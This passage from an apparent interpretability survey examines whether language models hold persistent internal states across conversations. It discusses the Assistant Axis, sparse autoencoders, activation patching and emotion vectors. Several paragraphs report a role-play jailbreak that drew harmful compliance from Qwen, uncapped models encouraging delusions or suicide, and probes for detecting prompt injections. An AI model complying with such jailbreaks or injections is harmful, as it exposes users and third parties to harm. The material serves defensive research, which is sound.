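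The cluster seems to reflect the documents' content. When Vasilenko gave the documents about other agents the same command format as the original, their average distance from the cluster changed by only 0.0009 in Llama. But the result depends on averaging activations over all tokens. With only the last token's activation, the paraphrases were no closer to each other than to the other documents. Length or completeness also seems to matter, since 88-word excerpts from the original document averaged 0.36 from the cluster's centre at layer 24, much further than complete documents about other agents.

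### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) followed activations through whole conversations in *The Assistant Axis*. The team instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, while answering 240 questions. For each role, they averaged activations over the tokens of responses that fitted it. They subtracted the mean for all fully played roles from the mean for the model's default behaviour as a helpful AI assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. It was close to the main direction in which the roles differed, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer.

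The axis also affects behaviour. Qwen normally introduced itself as a language model even when told to act as an economist. When the team steered it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Activations stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks. They drifted away when users discussed emotional problems as if in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature and awareness.

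The team tried to predict the position of the model's next response from an embedding of the latest user message. The embedding explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on the previous position.

This would be consistent with each message setting the feature anew, but the regressions cannot establish that. Messages within a conversation resemble each other, so the latest one carries information about earlier ones and could predict the model's position even if the model had reached it gradually. The change between responses also depends on the previous message, which the prediction left out. A more direct test would be to insert the same coding question at the same turn of a therapy conversation and a coding conversation. If both responses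 had the same position on the axis, the earlier drift would not have affected it.

### The way back and the effect of capping

In one conversation, the activations did return to the normal range. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Qwen's activations started far from the Assistant end and moved further away when the user asked about the character's background. They moved back when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but after the activations returned, it refused the next one, for help getting a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

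Lu and colleagues see this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". But in the other conversations, requests for explanations were among the messages that kept models near the Assistant end, so the new input may have moved the state back without any pull from the model's own dynamics. The jailbreak also remained in the context, which may be why Qwen still complied half the time. Showing that the state returns on its own would require messages that don't themselves move it.

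The team also prevented the drift with a method they call activation capping. If $v$ is the Assistant direction and $\tau$ the lowest permitted position along it, they replace each activation $h$ by

$$h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0).$$

If $v$ has length one and the limit is 5, an activation at position 3 moves to 5, while an activation at 7 does not move. The team set the limit at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded in the role-playing experiment, which was roughly the average for the default Assistant. They applied the limit at eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

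Capping reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four standard tests. Lu and colleagues also took conversations in which the uncapped models had encouraged delusions, social isolation or suicide, and sent the same user messages to the capped models. Qwen no longer affirmed the user's delusions, and Llama treated suicidal statements as signs of serious distress.

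A model's position along the axis therefore influences how it responds. But the cap acted at every token, so these results do not show whether the Assistant state would sustain itself without the cap. Capping only the first few responses and then letting the conversation continue would test this, although the model's earlier, more careful answers would still be in the context.

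## Telling context-dependent dynamics from static features

When a conversation about someone's troubles shifts a model's activations, the model may be carrying a state from one message to the next, or each message may be setting the same feature again. To tell these apart, take two prompts, A and B, that differ in one early passage and are identical afterwards. Let $s_t$ be the signal of interest at token $t$, such as the component of an activation along a chosen direction. Let $y(w)$ be the score the model gives to some output after it reads the word $w$. Context-dependent dynamics then require three things:

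- Persistence: the signal outlasts its cause, so $s_t^A\neq s_t^B$ at tokens after the passage, where the texts are the same again.
- Modulation: a later word has a different effect, so $y_A(w)-y_A(w_0)\neq y_B(w)-y_B(w_0)$ for a test word $w$ and a neutral word $w_0$.
- Causation: if the text stays as in A and only the signal changes to its value from B, the effect of the test word moves toward its value in B.

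The neutral word is there to remove simple shifts. Suppose "good" raises the score for a positive verdict from 2 to 3 after passage A, and from −1 to 0 after passage B. The scores are 3 lower after passage B, but "good" adds 1 in both cases, so this is a running total without modulation. If "good" instead lowered the score from −1 to −2 after passage B, that would be modulation. The recurrent sentiment network that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied met all three criteria in its handling of "not".

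A transformer could meet these criteria without passing anything from token to token. The early passage stays in the cache, so the model can attend to it at every later token and recompute the same signal. Determining whether the model stores the signal or recomputes it therefore requires a separate test.

### Splitting activations by timescale

Several methods test for persistence by separating the slowly changing part of an activation from the rest. Lubana and colleagues first projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it, which captured up to 80% of the variance for a context of 500 tokens. The baseline in their plots is important because some of this share is expected by chance. For example, 500 random directions capture about a quarter of the variance of a random vector with 2,000 dimensions. A high share also doesn't show whether a state sustains itself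 or copies a persistent input, since recordings of the two can be identical. Lubana and colleagues also found that activations take more dimensions to describe later in a text, whereas the number stayed nearly constant for an artificial signal with stationary statistics.

Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into two orthogonal parts. An attention module predicts one part from earlier activations, and a sparse code describes what is new at the current token. The predictable part tracked the events in a story and reflected the correct parse of garden-path sentences, whose beginnings suggest a wrong reading. However, the attention module belongs to the analysis tool, so these results show what can be predicted from earlier activations, not what the model itself carries forward.

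Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead reserve 20% of a sparse autoencoder's features for slow, high-level content. If $z_t$ is the vector of these features at token $t$, training minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_t,z_{t-1})\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(z_t,z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)},$$

where the sum runs over all texts in the training batch, including the token's own. The loss is low when the features resemble those at the previous token and differ from those in other texts. In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the reserved features grouped tokens by subject and by question, and the remaining features grouped them by part of speech. But the training objective rewards smoothness directly, so smooth features are weak evidence that the model has a slow state.

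*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes a method that learns the timescale of each feature instead of assigning it. Before building it, the team measured how long ordinary features last. If $p_j^{(t)}$ is the projection of the activation at token $t$ onto the direction of feature $j$, the remaining share after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid j\text{ active at }t\big]-\mathbb E[p_j]}{\mathbb E\big[p_j^{(t)}\mid j\text{ active at }t\big]-\mathbb E[p_j]}.$$

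If the projection averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature is active and 2 twenty tokens later, then $R_j(20)=0.25$.

For the shuffled control, the team joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the common subject. The signals faded faster in these texts than in natural documents. In a related test, feature activations from earlier tokens helped reconstruct later activations, but activations from shuffled documents did not. Patterns within sentences therefore cannot explain all the persistence. Repetition still could explain it, because a document about chess keeps mentioning chess, and each mention may activate the feature again. A stricter control would change one early passage and keep all the later text identical.

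The new autoencoder gives each feature a running state $m_j$, which moves part of the way toward the feature's current activation at every token:

$$m_j^{(t)}=m_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\big(a_j^{(t)}-m_j^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activation at the current token and $\lambda_j$ is a learned number of at most 0.999. At $\lambda_j=0.99$, half of the state remains after 69 tokens. Most features turned out to be fast, with a small tail of slow ones. The learned numbers also agreed with the measured persistence $R_j$, whereas the two groups of features in the temporal autoencoder did not clearly differ in it. With the slowest features alone, a simple classifier identified a text's current subject nearly as well as with features chosen using the subject labels.

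This running state exists in the autoencoder, not in the language model. Suppose a feature with $\lambda_j=0.99$ has an activation of 10 at one token and never fires again. The running state is 0.1 at that token and 0.003 after 350 more, so a sensitive classifier could still detect the event even if the model's own activations held no trace of it. The memory also did not improve reconstruction. The autoencoder with memory explained 93% of the variance in Pythia-160M, compared with 94% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and both explained 73% in Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary autoencoder already has access to any context in the current activation, so adding memory may help little.

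The same problem affects an experiment on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. The team had Gemma 2 2B reread records of another model's work and trained a classifier at the end of the untrusted text to detect whether it contained an injection. The classifier kept working better on the slow running states than on fast features or ordinary autoencoder features when applied up to 350 tokens later. The team suggests two reasons for this, the decaying running state and continued activation of the same features. Only the second would be a fact about the language model.

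In the same experiment, the team also edited the activation at the last token of a question asking whether an injection had occurred. They added or subtracted a direction built from slow features, at 10% of the activation's length. This shifted the yes-or-no answer more consistently than directions built from other features did. The result shows that the direction can influence an answer, but not that the injection's trace was carried there from the earlier text, because the edit was made at the token where the model answers.

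| Method | What counts as slow | Evidence | Criteria addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | The part that earlier activations predict | Recorded activations | Persistence, as a correlation |
| Temporal sparse autoencoder | A reserved 20% of features | Recorded activations and classifiers | Persistence, partly a product of the training objective |
| Persistent sparse autoencoder | Features with a high learned $\lambda_j$ | Recorded activations, shuffled control, edit at the answering token | Persistence, as a correlation, and a limited form of causation |

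None of these results is evidence for or against modulation, because the experiments did not compare the effect of the same later word under two values of the slow signal.

### One position and the rest of the context

A test of modulation has to separate the contribution of an edited position from that of everything else in the context. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* derives an exact decomposition for this. Let $\psi(h;K)$ be the model's response, where $h$ is the last token's activation at some layer and $K$ is everything else the later layers use. An original question gives $h^C$ and $K^C$, and a reworded version gives $h^T$ and $K^T$. Subtracting and adding the mixed term $\psi(h^C;K^T)$ gives

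$$\psi(h^T;K^T)-\psi(h^C;K^C)=\big[\psi(h^T;K^T)-\psi(h^C;K^T)\big]+\big[\psi(h^C;K^T)-\psi(h^C;K^C)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing one position within the reworded context. The second is the effect of changing the rest of the context while that position stays the same. Suppose, for example, that the response is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.

| | Original context | Reworded context |
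|---|---|---|
| Original last-token activation | 5 | 2 |
| Reworded last-token activation | 3 | −2 |

Rewording the question lowers the lead by 7. By the formula, the position accounts for −4 and the context for −3. If the position is instead changed first, in the original context, it accounts for −2 and the context for −5. The split depends on the order because the same change in activation has twice the effect in the reworded context. The difference between the position's two contributions, here −2, is the interaction. It is zero whenever the contributions of position and context add, and it has the same form as the modulation criterion.

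The team measured these quantities in Qwen3-32B on ReClor, a set of reading questions that require logical reasoning. They used 601 rewordings of 213 questions that the model had answered correctly. Rewording changed the right answer's lead over a fixed wrong answer by 1.15 on average, ignoring the sign. Patching only the last token's activation at layer 54 into the original run changed it by 0.90. For the same rewording, however, the two effects differed by 0.39 on average, about a third of the full effect. The 0.90 and 0.39 do not sum to 1.15 because all three are averages of absolute values.

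A more accurate model of the patch cannot close this gap. Predicting the patch's effect from the gradient at a single point gave an average error of 0.175, and adding up gradients along the path from one activation to the other reduced it to 0.130. The 0.39 would remain even with no prediction error, because it comes from the parts of the computation that the patch does not change.

In a further test, the team swapped the last token's activation at layer 52 and let the model compute layer 54, running all four combinations of activation and context. After only two layers, the change caused by the swap differed from the change caused by the rewording by a relative gap of 0.48. The rest of the context also had a larger effect on the answer (0.78) than the swapped activation (0.54). The interaction between activation and context averaged 0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero, but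 its absolute size averaged 0.20. Its sign therefore seems to differ between questions, although rounding errors also increase the average absolute size.

More broadly, the paper finds that failures are alike in size but not in direction. A score based on three numbers predicted which rewordings would cause an error: the right answer's original lead, the displacement at one layer, and how much that displacement grew over the next few layers. On a broad set of exam questions, the score ranked a failed rewording as riskier than a successful one about 95% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 91% in Gemma 4 31B. Without refitting, the Qwen score reached 93% on ReClor, slightly below the 96% for the original lead alone.

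The direction that repairs an error depends much more on context. On new questions, adding the difference between the original and reworded runs to the output of the attention step at layer 54 repaired 13 of 27 errors, while none of 108 random vectors of equal length repaired any. Across all rewordings, including those that had caused no error, the correction had no clear average benefit, partly because it also reversed the gains from rewordings that had helped.

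They then presented the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused an error in at least one order, 28 caused an error in only one. Corrections computed for the current order repaired 16 of 37 errors. Vectors from other questions with the same correct letter repaired the error in 10 of 148 trials, and random vectors in none of 148. When the team inserted the attention output from the original order into a changed order, the model chose the old letter in 24.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% normally. That edit was typically five times as long as the matching correction, so its strength may explain part of the effect. Still, the results are evidence against a single error direction that works in every context. They don't test persistence, since the edits and the answer were all at the last token.

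### Emotion as a test case

Emotion is a useful test of persistence because human emotions last. Someone who has just received terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onward. From these averages, they subtracted the average over all emotions and removed directions that also varied in neutral text.

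One of their tests comes close to the persistence criterion. A user says that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in words that are identical in both versions. In early layers, the happiness signal differed between the versions mainly at the word "hard" or "good". In late layers, a small difference continued through the description of the party and became large at the colon just before the model's reply.

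A signal that only decays cannot rise again after a stretch of identical text, so the rise at the colon suggests that the model either retrieves information from the earlier passage again when it prepares its answer or had kept that information in a form the happiness vector does not measure. The signal at the colon also predicted the emotion of the reply better than the signal at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 versus 0.59 over eight prompts).

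Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 short scenarios in which two people feel different emotions. When the text referred to one of them again, that person's emotion reappeared in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. They conclude that the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, not a character's lasting state.

Attention can produce this pattern without a lasting signal. Suppose the cache entry for "grieving" would contribute 10 units of sadness at full attention weight, and 200 other tokens would contribute none. If a later query matches all 201 entries equally well, the word gets a weight of 1/201 and adds only 0.05. If the word "her" creates a query that matches this entry better by 5 in the exponent, the weight becomes

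$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+200}\approx0.43,$$

and the entry adds 4.3. The sadness signal is almost absent at most tokens and strong when the text returns to the person concerned.

The team also looked for an emotional signal that is always active. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was expressed, hidden or irrelevant to the topic. It identified the emotion from 15 options with 39% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give about 7%. But on natural documents, the passages with the strongest readings had little recognisable emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues. The team infers that a lasting emotional state, if there is one, is probably either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values. They do not rule out a persistent activation that their methods missed.

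*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reliance on later retrieval in a task that doesn't involve emotion. Its texts describe objects being put into, removed from or moved between seven boxes, and end with a question about one box. Classifiers trained on CodeLlama-13B's activation at the last token predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%), but classifiers for the location of every object stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). The model therefore seems to gather the facts about one box when asked about it, instead of keeping an updated list of all boxes. This evidence is also limited to what linear classifiers can detect.

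### Why a decodable signal need not be stored

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) at first seems to contradict these results. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B wrote replies of up to 512 tokens to messages that expressed one of six emotions or none. A small network then predicted the emotion in the user's message from the activation at one token of the reply and that token's position. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded sooner.

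The two studies measured different things. Sofroniew and colleagues used fixed directions that represent the concept of an emotion, whereas Zhang and Zhong trained a network to use anything that correlates with the user's emotion. If angry messages are often about landlords, a reply about tenancy law is evidence about the user's mood even if it doesn't represent anger.

The reply itself provides clues to the user's emotion. When another model classified the emotion expressed in the replies, its label matched the user's emotion 44% of the time for Qwen and 38% for Llama, averaged over the seven categories, compared with 14% for guessing. An activation that represents only the reply's text would therefore predict the user's emotion better than chance. Zhang and Zhong suggest that a sustained calming or sympathetic tone explains why anger and fear last.

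A second source is the user's message, which stays in the context for the whole reply. An activation in a transformer depends on all the text so far. If the message determines the emotion and any attention head keeps reading from it, a classifier can succeed at token 400 of the reply even if nothing at tokens 1 to 399 carried the emotion forward. The classifier's success shows that the information is available at that token, but not how it got there or whether the model uses it.

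Forcing the same neutral reply after every message would remove the clues in the reply. Replacing the message's cache entries with neutral ones after the first 20 tokens of that reply would also prevent later tokens from attending to the message directly. If the classifier still worked at token 400, the early tokens of the reply must have stored the emotion. Even that would show only persistence, not modulation or causation.

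### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would edit the slow part of the activation at one position and keep the text fixed. One could use the messages about the marriage, with the activation at the full stop after "hard" or "good" as the target. Punctuation is a reasonable place to start because the slow features in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* fire there more often than one would expect from its frequency. Let $v$ be a slow direction of length one, learned from other texts, and let $\tilde h_p$ be the activation at the same position $p$ in the other message. The edit at one layer is

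$$h_p'=h_p+\big[(\tilde h_p-h_p)\cdot v\big]\,v .$$

This changes the slow component by a natural amount and leaves the other components of $h_p$ unchanged. The researcher measures persistence by comparing the edited and unedited runs at later tokens, in layers above the edit.

For modulation, the researcher ends the same neutral text with a test word, such as "party", or a neutral word, such as "meeting". If $y$ is the model's preference for congratulations over sympathy and a prime marks the edited run, the change in the test word's effect is

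$$G=\big[y'(w)-y'(w_0)\big]-\big[y(w)-y(w_0)\big].$$

Suppose "party" raises this preference by 3 more than "meeting" does without the edit, but by only 1 more with it. Then $G=-2$, so the slow signal has changed how the model responds to the word. If the edit instead lowered the preference by 2 after both words, $G$ would be zero. Pushes of equal length along fast features should have a smaller effect. Otherwise, the result may reflect a general disturbance.

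The last step is to restore the original cache entries at position $p$ just before the test word. The crossed design for cache and text separates the effect of the words from that of the internal trace. Restoring the entries then tests whether the trace is still confined to position $p$ or is also stored in the cache entries of later tokens.

| Signal at later tokens | Effect of the test word | After restoring the entries at $p$ | Interpretation |
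|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | – | Later tokens infer the signal from the original passage, or the edit missed it |
| Changed | Unchanged | – | The signal persists but does not modulate the response |
| Unchanged | Changed | Effect disappears | The model reads the stored entry only when the test word calls for it |
| Changed | Changed | Both changes disappear | Later tokens keep reading the one altered entry |
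| Changed | Changed | Both changes remain | Later tokens carry the state forward themselves |

A null result in the first row would be ambiguous, because the original passage remains in the cache and may outweigh the edit. It would help to repeat the experiment with the passage's cache entries replaced by neutral ones after position $p$. If the edit then had an effect, that would mean the model can use a signal stored at $p$ but normally relies on the passage.

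Published experiments have carried out parts of this design. The move-tracking edit by Shih and colleagues meets the causation criterion for a single step, but they had trained the model for that task. The effect also depended on attention to the edited token, which suggests reading on demand. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed a later answer through the cache alone, but their edit covered many tokens and layers, and they inserted the concept themselves rather than editing a slow signal the model had produced.

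Tang and colleagues found that "remove" instructions create an internal tag that suppresses the object wherever it is, not just in the box the instruction names. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the resulting errors. This is evidence that the tag affects later answers, but the tag is a crude kind of state because it does not record which box changed.

For emotion, the nearest experiment is Sofroniew and colleagues' test of preferences. They asked the model to choose between two activities and, without changing the text, added an emotion vector only at the tokens that described one of them. They measured the choice a few tokens later. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with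 the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

An edit to earlier tokens can therefore change a later decision through the cache. But this edit was half the average length of an activation, applied at several layers, and the answer followed almost immediately. A full test would shrink the edit to natural size, put a long neutral passage between the activities and the choice, and measure the emotion signal throughout that passage.
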